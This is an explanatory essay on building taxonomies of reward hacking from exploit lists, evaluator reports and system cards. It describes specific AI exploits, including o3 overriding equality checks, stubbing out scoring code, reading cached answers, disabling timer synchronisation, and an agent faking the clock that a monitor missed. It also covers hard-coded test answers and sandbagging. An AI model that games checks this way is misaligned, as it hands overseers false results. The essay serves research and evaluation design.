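# Building reward-hacking taxonomies from public exploit lists, evaluator reports and system cards

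## What reward hacks are and what outsiders can see of them

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by exploiting how the scoring or the set-up works, against the task designers' intentions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The environment is the task together with the tools, files and scoring code around it. The verifier, or grader, is the part that scores the attempts. It can be a set of unit tests (small automatic checks on a program), a script, or another model acting as judge. An episode is one complete attempt, and a transcript is its written record.

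The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives the examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests standing in for working code. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, describes a toy experiment in which the stand-in is too weak. A language model receives six digits and a rule that turns each digit into a pair of digits. The right answer is the twelve-digit string that joins the six pairs, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A model that works out that pair and fills the other ten places with anything earns the same reward as a model that solves the whole task. Training then reinforces the hack just as it would reinforce a real solution, as *Coding or Cheating?*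 (2026) points out about training on software tasks.

### Gaming the score and tampering with it

Much of the older literature uses the term "specification gaming", often as a synonym for reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. The best-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a model that acts in an environment step by step) trained to maximise the score, which the researchers assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to knock over three targets whenever they reappeared. It caught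 fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The scoring code worked as its programmers intended, but the researchers had chosen a score that could be maximised without finishing the race.

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that found a bug in the Atari game Qbert. After completing the first level, the agent hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the game failed to move on to the second level, and the agent collected close to a million points before time ran out. The researchers could not explain why, and no designer had chosen to reward hopping this way. They had trained the agent with an evolution strategy, which randomly varies a network and combines the best-scoring variants. This differs from standard reinforcement learning but creates the same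 pressure towards high scores. Another of their Qbert agents behaved more like the boat, exploiting the rules as written. It lured an enemy into following it off the edge, lost a life, earned enough points from the kill to gain a new life, and repeated the cycle.

In this contrast, reward tampering means raising the score by exploiting or changing the implementation of the scoring rather than the stated objective. The boat race is gaming and the Qbert bug is tampering. Krakovna and colleagues use the term more narrowly. They treat exploiting simulator bugs as a class of specification gaming, and reserve "reward tampering" for an agent that manipulates the objective where it is physically located, as code on a computer or as preferences in a user's head.

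*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines the narrow sense formally. It writes the reward in a state S as R(S; Θ), where Θ is the parameters of the reward function. The intended Θ would encourage the task the designer has in mind, and the implemented Θ is the one in the computer. The designer hopes the two will match under certain conditions, which typically include the agent leaving the source code and the training feedback alone. An agent tampers with the reward function when it causes one of those conditions to fail. It can also tamper with the function's input by corrupting the information about the state that the function receives. The definition excludes gaming, in which an agent merely finds states that a mistaken function scores highly.

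The Qbert bug is hard to classify by that test. Since nobody knew the cause, the paper's readers cannot tell whether the hopping altered the game's score-keeping or only reached a state that buggy code rewards. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detection methods, uses an even stricter definition, under which the model must directly modify the mechanism that computes its reward, for instance by replacing a checking function with one that always reports a pass. The number of "tampering" cases therefore depends a good deal on the definition used, so when compiling cases it is better to record what the agent exploited or altered (the choice of score, a bug, or the scoring code itself) before choosing a label.

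*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models. It contrasts models that interfere with the check, by overwriting unit tests or ending a program early, with models that leave the check alone and give answers that pass only because it is too weak. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of hack need different remedies, and guarding the scoring code would not have prevented the boat's exploit.

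### Flaw, exploit and intent

Catalogs of reward hacks often conflate three things that a taxonomy has to separate. The environment flaw is the property that makes a hack possible, such as an answer file the model can read. The exploit is what the model did to take advantage of the flaw. The intent is whether the model knew, as far as anyone can tell, that it was going against its designers' wishes.

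Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The verifier is a short script that loads the model's file, calls the function on three lists, compares the results with the right answers, and reports a pass if the program finishes without an error. The script runs the model's code inside its own program, and this flaw allows two different exploits. The model can add a line that ends the program with a success status before any comparison runs, or it can redefine equality so that every comparison comes out true. Running the submission as a separate program and comparing its output from outside would stop both exploits here. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documents a case of the second exploit. OpenAI's model o3 returned an object that overrode the equality operator, and the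 scoring code accepted every element as a match.

One exploit is a function that returns hard-coded answers for the three test lists instead of computing them. CAISI, the US government's evaluator of AI models, found test-specific logic of this sort in its own evaluation logs. The model may have copied the answers from the test file if the environment left that file readable, but it doesn't need the file if the instructions print the same three lists as examples. Hiding the file fixes only the first environment, while the second needs new test lists. A reader can't tell which fix applies if an entry records only "hard-coded the answers".

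Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that builders of coding environments usually copy a whole public repository and reset it to a point before some bug was fixed. The later fix can remain in the copied history. NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, found agents searching that history for information about later versions of the code. It also reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers with web search tools. The exploit in both cases is retrieving a published answer, but the flaw is leftover history in the first and an open internet connection in the second.

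Intent is the hardest of the three to establish. The question makes sense for language models, unlike the boat, which had no notion of what a race is for. After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its conduct was what the user wanted. In two further cases from the same report, the evidence for intent did not match the evidence for the other two. In a task about solving programming-contest problems, the agent often assumed that the answers were available to it and wrote code to read them, but no such answers existed. METR counted these runs as reward hacking, although the environment contained no flaw of the kind the model was trying to use. In another task, models were allowed only a small set of operations from a software library. They often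 used forbidden ones, and an imperfect checker frequently let these through with very high scores. METR left this task out of its count because it could not tell whether the models had adopted a strategy or forgotten the instruction.

A taxonomy of environment flaws would reverse both decisions. It would include the leaky checker whatever the model was thinking, and exclude the imaginary answer file because there is no flaw to classify. NIST, whose concern is measurement, reaches a similar position. It holds that an unintended solution undermines a test because it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that. Evidence about the model's intent is still worth recording in a separate column.

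### Cheating in training and cheating in evaluations

METR calls cheating on evaluations "reward hacking", but notes that the term is not strictly accurate. A model under evaluation receives no reward for its score, since nobody adjusts it afterwards to make the high-scoring behaviour more likely. METR interprets the cheating as evidence that the model learned in training that cheating is rewarded, and now also cheats on tasks that presumably resemble the training ones. NIST uses "reward hacking" for training and "cheating" for evaluations.

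Inferring what happened in training from behavior in evaluations is reasonable but uncertain. Outsiders cannot inspect the training environments to see how closely they resemble the evaluations, and a capable model might work out an exploit on the spot. METR suggests that some of its tasks may have prompted exploits by showing the model the entire scoring function. When o3 replaced METR's scoring code with a stub that always reported success, the transcript showed that this code could be replaced, but not whether any of OpenAI's training environments had the same weakness. Attempts to read answers that did not exist may be better evidence about training, because there was no answer file to prompt them. METR gave a similar reason for counting these attempts.

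A taxonomy needs to record where each case happened, because an evaluator's report is direct evidence about flaws in the evaluator's environments but only indirect evidence about flaws in a developer's.

### What a taxonomy of flaws is for

Sorting hacks by flaw is useful because the flaw is the part an environment's builder can change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that incentivise misaligned behaviour. According to METR, penalising a model for every hack that a monitor catches also rewards hacks that the monitor misses, which is a reason to prefer repairing the environment. Some repairs can be automated. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), weaker models such as GPT-5.6-Luna strengthened the verifiers in three collections of tasks, and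 stronger agents then succeeded less often in attacking them.

A list of known flaws and exploits also shapes what detectors look for. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a system in which language models review each transcript against a rubric. The rubric lists the known cheating risks for the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. Unforeseen kinds of cheating can only be flagged under a general "other" category.

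Finally, a taxonomy helps testers decide what to test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants chosen weaknesses in command-line tasks so that software can flag with certainty any episode where an agent uses one. An earlier version of the method, built on text games, hid a solution file and flagged any attempt to read it. Nobody has to judge the transcripts, which removes one source of error, but such a test measures only the hacks that somebody thought to plant.

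### What training logs hold and published cases lack

A developer who wants to build a taxonomy can start from its own training logs, which contain successful hacks, failed hacks and honest attempts. It can also open the environment behind each one. Anthropic published some findings from its logs in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and how the model behaved, usually published at release.) The company sampled several hundred thousand training transcripts, used tools built on an earlier model to summarise them and rate the summaries for surprising or concerning behaviour, and had researchers review summaries and transcripts. The most notable finding was that the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it shortcut its task. Attempts appeared in about 0.05 percent of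 training episodes and successful attempts in about 0.01 percent.

Each of those figures requires information that a list of successful hacks does not contain. Only someone who recorded the failed attempts could know that roughly one in five succeeded. The percentages are base rates, or shares of all episodes of a given kind, so calculating them requires a count of the episodes without misbehaviour. Anthropic could also say that the behaviour was rare even where it would have been feasible and useful, because it knew of opportunities the model had passed up. A developer can see more than outsiders can, but its view is still incomplete, since Anthropic's figures include only what its summarising tools detected.

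Outsiders see the finding and the percentages but not the transcripts or the environments, and often they see only an anecdote. For example, people retell the Qbert case for the million points the agent scored by exploiting a bug. They leave out a result that anyone estimating the exploit's frequency would need. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that the same network, from different starting conditions, failed to exploit the bug in 22 of 30 test runs.

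Accounts of reward hacks reach the public through three main channels. A crowdsourced list collects examples of specification gaming from across the field, and it had around 60 entries when Krakovna and colleagues described it in April 2020. Outside evaluators such as METR and CAISI report the cheating they find while measuring what models can do. Developers publish research papers and system cards, some of which cover training directly. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on reward hacking and lying in training environments.

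A few public datasets narrow the gap by including runs without successful hacks. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) covers 331 hackable environments and includes legitimate solutions and failed attempts as well as 3,632 transcripts of exploits. Its compilers began by adding a passage to the agent's prompt to draw out hacks, so it is a better guide to elicited hacks, which a prompt or special training is meant to produce, than to natural ones, which appear without elicitation. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of 10,919 evaluation transcripts with 103 natural examples of what it calls generalized reward hacking, meaning attempts to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. MALT also includes 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as benign and 8,229 more that METR presumes to be. METR found its examples of hacking by investigating anomalous scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack",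 and it warns that the frequency of its labels is not a meaningful measure of the base rate.

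## Using the crowdsourced list of specification gaming examples

The crowdsourced list began in April 2018, when Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, posted *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She merged stories of AI systems gaming their objectives from several collections into one spreadsheet of about 30 entries. She drew on a web page by the writer Gwern Branwen, a blog post by Alex Irpan on the difficulties of reinforcement learning, examples from Catherine Olsson and others, and a 2018 paper by Joel Lehman and colleagues on surprising results in digital evolution. Anyone could submit more examples through a public form.

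When Krakovna reviewed the project around the start of 2020, readers had sent in 20 more examples through the form, and she had spent roughly ten hours in total creating and maintaining the list. Other people had done the hard work of finding and summarising the cases. She put them in a common format, clarified or shortened some summaries, and decided which ones to include. Ten hours for 50 entries is 12 minutes each, which is enough for editing but hardly enough to read each paper closely, let alone rerun an experiment, so an entry is only as reliable as its original source.

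Krakovna includes a behaviour only if it is clearly a hack, and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal or surprising. Krakovna and colleagues contrast a robot that games its reward with Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts and helped it beat Lee Sedol. Both are unexpected ways of meeting an objective, but they differ in whether the designers wanted the result. In the same post, Krakovna and colleagues concede that such solutions lie on a spectrum with no objective way to tell them apart, so inclusion in the list depends on the curator's judgement.

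### What a row contains

The stored copy of the *Specification Gaming Examples* spreadsheet has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. Its eight columns give a short title, a description of usually one or two sentences, a link to a video or image, the authors and year, the name of the original source, a link to that source, a credit to whoever brought the case to the list, and a link for that credit. It has no column for the scoring code, the number of runs or the kind of flaw.

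A later copy is more useful for building a taxonomy because it labels the type of system and splits each description into an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. In one entry, the intended goal is to move a block to a target position on a table, the robotic arm moves the table instead, and the misspecified goal is to minimise the distance between the block and the target point. This copy circulates under the title *Goal Misgeneralisation*, although that term properly refers to a different failure, in which a system trained on a correct objective still learns the wrong goal. Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew for help writing more structured descriptions in a version of her post that Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database* stored in March 2026.

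The extra fields need checking, though. This copy lists the intended goal for the Qbert agent that lured an enemy off the edge as playing in a human-like manner, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues were comparing training methods by their Atari scores. Krakovna and colleagues accept that it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole when the aim is to develop algorithms. So the "intended goal" can be an editor's reconstruction. Another entry describes the wrong case. In the older copy, a game developer had to remove a strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. In the later copy, the same entry describes creatures that bred in order to eat their young, which belongs to a different simulation from 1994. The mistake may be the copyist's rather than Krakovna's, but a coder who trusted the row would count one case twice and miss the other.

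### How large the list is and what is on it

The list grew quickly at first and then slowly. It had grown from 30 entries to 50 when Krakovna reviewed it, and to around 60 by April 2020. The copy with nothing later than 2021 has 62, and the copy with nothing later than 2023 has 69. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (October 2023) puts the total at over 70. None of these counts supports the "hundreds of examples" claimed in Longterm Wiki's summary. They also don't show how many entries the live spreadsheet holds in December 2026 or what the latest additions are. Anyone who cites it should count the entries in the live sheet, note the date and keep a copy.

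The table below sorts the 69 entries in the later copy by that copy's own system labels and by the year of the original source. It combines the evolutionary methods into one category.

| Kind of system | Before 2000 | 2000–09 | 2010–16 | 2017–19 | 2020–23 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 2 | 24 |
| Language models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
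| Learned reward models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other or unknown | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 11 | 33 | 9 | 69 |

These labels describe how a system learned rather than the environment it acted in. Robots appear under both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning, and more than 20 entries, spread over most of the rows, take place in video or board games.

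Nearly half the entries date from 2017 to 2019, the years around the list's creation. Since the older copy, the list has gained nine entries, six of them about language models, and lost two. None of the seven language-model entries shows a model working with files and running code, as most of the hacks that METR and CAISI report do. The closest precedents are two cases from 2013 involving GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolutionary search. In one, GenProg had to fix a sorting program and was scored on whether the output was in order, so it made the program output an empty list. In the other, the score came from comparing the program's output with a file of correct output, so GenProg deleted the file and had the program output nothing.

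Some of the newer entries fit the list's criterion for inclusion poorly. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened a user. The listed misspecified goal is predicting the most likely next word, but the entry doesn't identify a score that the threat raised. Another covers Galactica, a science model from Meta that invented papers. Its listed misspecified goal, assisting scientists in writing papers, is nearly the same as the intended one. A taxonomy of environment flaws can leave out both entries.

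### How cases get onto the list

The mix of entries depends heavily on who collected them. In the 62-entry copy, more than a third come from two collections, with 14 from Lehman and colleagues' paper and ten from Branwen's page. The paper covers surprises in evolutionary computing, which helps explain why evolutionary search is the largest category. Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2020 DeepMind post, supplied five entries, and in all five the agent fooled a reward model or classifier that had learned from examples or human feedback. Only one other entry, a robot hand that tricked human evaluators, closely resembles them. Without Leike's entries, a reader might have concluded that such flaws were rare.

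The form has a different selection effect, because someone has to notice a hack, find it memorable and take the trouble to describe it. Krakovna thinks the list spread partly because it is fun to read, and she saw many people post their favourite examples on Twitter. That attention brought in new submissions, so the amusing examples helped attract more like them. Such examples still circulate. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) opens with simulated creatures that were bred for speed and grew tall so they could fall over, a tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents by making moves absurdly far away, and an agent that put its own name on valuable discoveries. The first story dates from 1994 and the last from 1984.

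A spreadsheet with one line per case also suits hacks that are easy to describe in a sentence and show visually. Of the 62 entries, 28 have a video or image, and most of these show games or simulated bodies. Neither of the GenProg cases has one. Some hacks, such as a program reading a file it should have ignored, have nothing visual to show.

Most entries come from research papers, but some have much weaker support. The entry on an image classifier that inferred labels from where files were stored on a hard drive cites only a Hacker News comment, and the entry on the arm that moved the table cites only a GitHub bug report. Another entry, on an agent that makes a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, includes a warning that this may be an intended feature. A coder should record the type of source for each case, because a tweet and a paper with repeated runs support different conclusions.

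Collecting cases from a wider range of sources brings in less striking examples, but the evidence is weaker. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, which the Reward Hacking in the Wild project gathered from public posts and labelled with a language model. The labels include reward hacking for 217 reports and test tampering for 45. About 41 percent of the reports describe no real damage, so the collection includes many incidents that nobody would have nominated for Krakovna's list. The project warns that the reports are unverified, and the 6 percent labelled as reward hacking is a share of complaints, not of the tasks that agents attempted.

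### Three entries and their sources

A coder can tell from the one-line entry for the boat race that hitting targets earned more reward than racing, but not who decided to reward hitting targets. OpenAI says the researchers used the game's own score. Krakovna and colleagues use the case to illustrate badly designed reward shaping, meaning extra rewards along the way that make a task easier to learn, which suggests instead that someone added a reward to help the agent. The remedy is to redesign the reward if it was badly shaped, or to test it against the task before training if it was borrowed.

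Tracing the case this far helps with classification. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a value Φ(s) and, ignoring any discount for delay, adds a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from s to s′. These rewards add up to zero around any closed loop, so the agent gains nothing from them by circling. The boat, however, was rewarded for hitting its targets on every lap. Two entries from the 1990s share this flaw. A simulated bicycle was rewarded for approaching a goal and not penalised for moving away, so it rode in circles. A soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball stood beside it and vibrated. The three behaviours belong in one category, although they look unrelated, because each agent was rewarded for a step it could repeat without getting any further.

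The Lego entry cites a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it flipped the red block over. Accounts of the reward differ. In the older copy of the list, the agent earned reward when the bottom face of the red block rose above a certain height. In the later copy, the objective was to raise that face as high as possible. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent earned reward for the height of the bottom face when the agent was not touching the block, a condition missing from both copies.

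The difference between the descriptions affects what the flaw was. If the blocks are equally tall, the red block's bottom face is one block's height above the table whether the block is properly stacked or lying upside down on the table. With a threshold at or below that height, flipping would earn exactly as much as stacking. If the reward grew with height, lifting the block into the air would have earned more than flipping it, but flipping would have been easier to learn. Krakovna and colleagues propose two further conditions: the top face of the red block must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. These would rule out the flip under any of the three descriptions. A coder can safely record that the reward measured one feature of a stacked block rather than whether the blocks were stacked, but needs Popov and colleagues' paper to say more.

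The later copy of the third entry omits the bug that caused the failure. Ziegler and colleagues were training a language model on human preferences in 2019 when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what people rated worst. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the output stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that governs how far the model may drift from natural language. The older copy, which titles the entry "Text generator", quotes this explanation from the paper. The later copy renames it "Negative sentiment" and gives the misspecified goal as coherent text that maximises positive human feedback, almost the reverse of what the faulty code rewarded. A coder using the older row would file the case under errors in the reward code, which can be addressed by testing that code, while a coder using the later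 row would be led to treat it as a case of human approval being a poor stand-in for quality.

### What the list leaves out

The original sources can supply a flaw that the list leaves out, but they don't cover runs that nobody wrote up. The list has no field for the number of attempts, even where the paper gives one, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues do for Qbert. It has no failed hacks, because people rarely write about an agent that tries to cheat and scores badly. The list is meant to collect examples, not occurrences, so a hack that happens a thousand times in the same way gets at most one row.

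*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that records every run, shows how much context a list entry can leave out. It gave coding agents difficult programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit most of the test cases and the script that ran them. On 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded test answers once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI never. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers, the counts were four, three and two. The rate of hard-coding rose from 0–2 percent to 22–44 percent, although the agents and their access to the tests were the same. An entry reading "coding agent hard-codes the test answers" would be true of both sets but would not show how much the faulty tests had raised the rate.

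The same experiment produced failures and ambiguous cases that a list of successes would miss or misdescribe. Claude Code sometimes hard-coded only a few of the test cases and still failed the visible tests. Gemini deleted the test script in about 3 percent of the 145 runs, which would sound the same in a one-line description as GenProg deleting the file of correct output. But GenProg passed because it deleted the file, whereas Gemini's solutions were correct. Gabor and colleagues attribute Gemini's deletions to a habit of tidying up after itself, and counted them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. In one further run, Gemini altered the test script although its solution would have passed the original. Telling these cases apart requires the transcript, the submitted program and the original test files, none of which the list includes.

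### Existence, teaching and an empty category

The list works well for showing that a kind of flaw exists and that some optimiser has found it, since one well-documented case is enough. It is also useful for teaching. Krakovna found that people shown a single example tend to reply that the designers could simply close that loophole. Fifty examples make this reply less convincing, because each loophole looks obvious only in hindsight. Other users valued having cases on hand that they knew were real and could trace to a source.

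In the 2020 DeepMind post, a first attempt at sorting the list, Krakovna and colleagues group examples by cause: badly shaped rewards, incomplete descriptions of the desired outcome, errors in rewards learned from people, and bugs in simulators. They argue that simulator bugs are relevant outside simulators because the underlying problem is a designer's false assumption. A system managing road traffic, for example, could exploit a security hole that its designers had assumed did not exist. The argument is plausible, but the list offers limited support for it because, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* points out, most clear examples of specification gaming come from toy environments.

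Evolutionary search accounts for 38 percent of the entries in the later copy and language models for 10 percent, but these figures reflect which collections Krakovna merged and who filled in the form. They cannot show which systems hack more often or which flaws a builder should fix first.

A category can be empty even though the behavior it describes is possible. In her review, Krakovna wrote that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of the reward channel, the route by which the score reaches the agent. She thought this was probably because the agents of the time had too few actions available to them. A few months later, the DeepMind post still had to illustrate reward tampering with hypothetical cases, such as an AI system that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value.

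The GenProg case supports her explanation. GenProg could write programs that deleted files, and it deleted the file its score depended on, years before anyone trained a language model to use a command line. Whether that counts as control of the reward channel depends on the definition, but the agents in the boat race and in Qbert could not have done anything like it. Later cases in this category came from language models with access to files, such as o3, which replaced METR's scoring code. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to do so, though in under 1 percent of episodes and after a curriculum that may have no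 counterpart in ordinary training. Someone building a taxonomy should therefore keep a category even if it has no cases, and note whether the systems on record could have acted that way.

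## Using outside evaluators' reports of cheating on tasks

An outside evaluator runs models on a set of tasks and reports how well they do. When a model cheats, the evaluator has the complete transcript, the task with its scoring code, and a count of all the runs, none of which are in Krakovna's list.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an analysis of 6,390 test transcripts from evaluations that often produce dozens of pages per run. Evaluators therefore use software or other models to search for cheating, and the rates they report depend on how well the search works.

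Evaluators also don't always see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. For OpenAI's o3, METR wrote a prompt for a model to rate how likely a chain of thought was to involve reward hacking. OpenAI ran this classifier on 2,752 of METR's past queries and sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten random others. The high-scoring chains of thought contained reasoning about hacking that closely matched o3's visible output. For o3, at least, METR probably missed little by working mostly from the output.

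### Hacking rates for o3

METR tested o3 before its release on HCAST, a collection of mainly software tasks, and RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in AI research engineering. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of the HCAST runs and about 30 percent of the RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. These figures come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released one.

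METR thinks visible scoring code may explain the gap, because o3 could read all of it on RE-Bench and so bypass it more easily. But RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding (the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its commands), so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

The way METR searched probably widened the gap too. Scores on HCAST tasks cannot exceed 1, so cheating there can't be spotted from an impossibly high score. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious runs, and people checked those. On RE-Bench, METR looked for anomalously high scores and then read every run in the three task families where it had found hacks. The full reading turned up far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. METR did not do a complete reading of HCAST runs.

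RE-Bench also has so few tasks that one of them can account for most of the hacking rate. METR counted only six of the seven tasks. If those six had equal numbers of runs, the task that o3 hacked every time would account for about 17 of the 30 percentage points.

One of METR's examples involves two separate flaws. The task was to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, that the scoring code would time and check against a known correct answer. The function that o3 submitted searched the chain of functions that had called it, found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off synchronisation, the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the measured time was close to zero. The two flaws were that the submission could reach the answer in memory and that it could interfere with the timer. Moving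 the answer elsewhere would fix only the first. According to o3's comment in the code, the function would run a real kernel whenever it was not being scored, so someone who tried it by hand might have seen nothing wrong.

In the second example, o3 replaced METR's scoring code with a stub that always passed. The task was built on programming-contest problems in Rust, and the stub let o3 submit a trivial program for every problem. The task's flaw was that the submission could modify the checking code. The first stub failed because the scoring script expected a different type of function, so o3 worked out the cause and rewrote the stub. A one-line entry would record only the working version and leave out how much effort the exploit took, which the transcript shows.

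METR had tested its tasks on people and models to make the tasks robust to cheating. The people had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who hacked a task in this way. Testing tasks on people is therefore a poor way to find flaws that allow this kind of cheating.

### Telling the model not to cheat

METR also tested whether clearer instructions would stop o3 from hacking. It used a RE-Bench task called Optimize LLM Foundry, in which the model has to make a training script run faster. METR ran each version of the prompt 20 times and recorded how often the model's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results:

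| Added to the original prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to solve the task as its designer probably meant it to be solved | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A statement that Alzheimer's researchers would use the script, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, a measured rate of 80 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. The test therefore can't rank the five prompts or show that asking for the intended method increased hacking. But o3 did plan to hack in most runs, whatever METR added to the prompt. The test covers one model and one task, and METR warns that o3 could probably tell that the story about Alzheimer's research was contrived.

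Stronger wording had a clearer effect in a later experiment. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. One prompt told the models to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent with the original prompt to 8.5 percent with the strictest, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

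The instructions also shifted the models' cheating away from searching the web and towards probing the infrastructure that ran the test. If a coder pooled cases from all three prompts, the mix of flaws would partly reflect the mix of prompts, so the prompt needs its own column. Kouremetis also found that a prompt increased cheating in four models. This result is weaker because the 1,518 transcripts include only one run for each combination of model, task and prompt, or 23 runs per model under each prompt.

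### MALT, a labelled set of transcripts

METR's MALT dataset, published in October 2025, contains 10,919 transcripts covering 403 tasks and 21 models. METR made 7,179 of them public and withheld the rest because publishing transcripts of private tasks could leak those tasks into the training data of future models.

MALT's 103 natural examples of reward hacking fall under two labels: bypassing a task's constraints and ignoring its instructions. In one run, an agent was supposed to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model, but it skipped the training and submitted a link to the original model. In another, the agent wrote responses itself and trained on them, although the task prohibited training on hand-written responses.

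Other labels cover giving up early (32 natural examples), reasoning about the nature of the task (15), and a miscellaneous group (34) that includes hard-coded answers. METR keeps hard-coding separate because some users may consider it less relevant than bypassing the scoring. Gabor and colleagues count hard-coding as reward hacking in EvilGenie. Anyone combining the two datasets therefore has to search MALT's miscellaneous group as well.

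Another 1,505 elicited runs show sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, rather than reward hacking. METR also tried prompting models to hack, but this did not work very well. In the sandbagging runs, the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it was following instructions, so METR had another model edit out such remarks. It put every reasoning trace in the dataset through the same process, including those from natural runs. METR checked a hundred runs and found no incorrect edits, but any reasoning quoted from MALT may differ from what the model originally wrote.

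METR warns against dividing 103 by 10,919 to conclude that models hack in about 0.9 percent of runs, because of how it built the dataset. Its searches relied on anomalous scores, which some tasks are more likely than others to produce, as well as keywords and some automated classification. METR also did not choose the runs for manual review at random. The total also includes the 1,505 runs in which METR had told the model to do something else.

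The unreviewed runs add more uncertainty, because METR expects about 6 percent of its 8,229 presumed-benign labels to be wrong. That would be about 490 runs, nearly five times the number of confirmed reward hacks. Nobody knows how many of those 490 runs contain hacking rather than some other labelled behaviour.

MALT is more useful for testing detectors and for finding examples of flaws. METR had models score the reviewed transcripts for signs of misbehaviour. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of benign runs, the best model caught 87 percent of the reward hacks. If one run in a hundred contained a hack, it would raise nearly six false alarms for every hack it caught, so people would still have to check each flag.

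An agent that had to make a program faster replaced the clock function so that the scoring code would measure a thousandth of the real time. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as a monitor, gave this run a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. The exploit differs from the one in o3's kernel, but both tasks had the same flaw, which was that the submission could interfere with the clock.

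### Cheating on the longest tasks

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR ran its own evaluations on public models and on models the companies shared with it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16 percent of the apparently successful runs on the tasks that take people longest.

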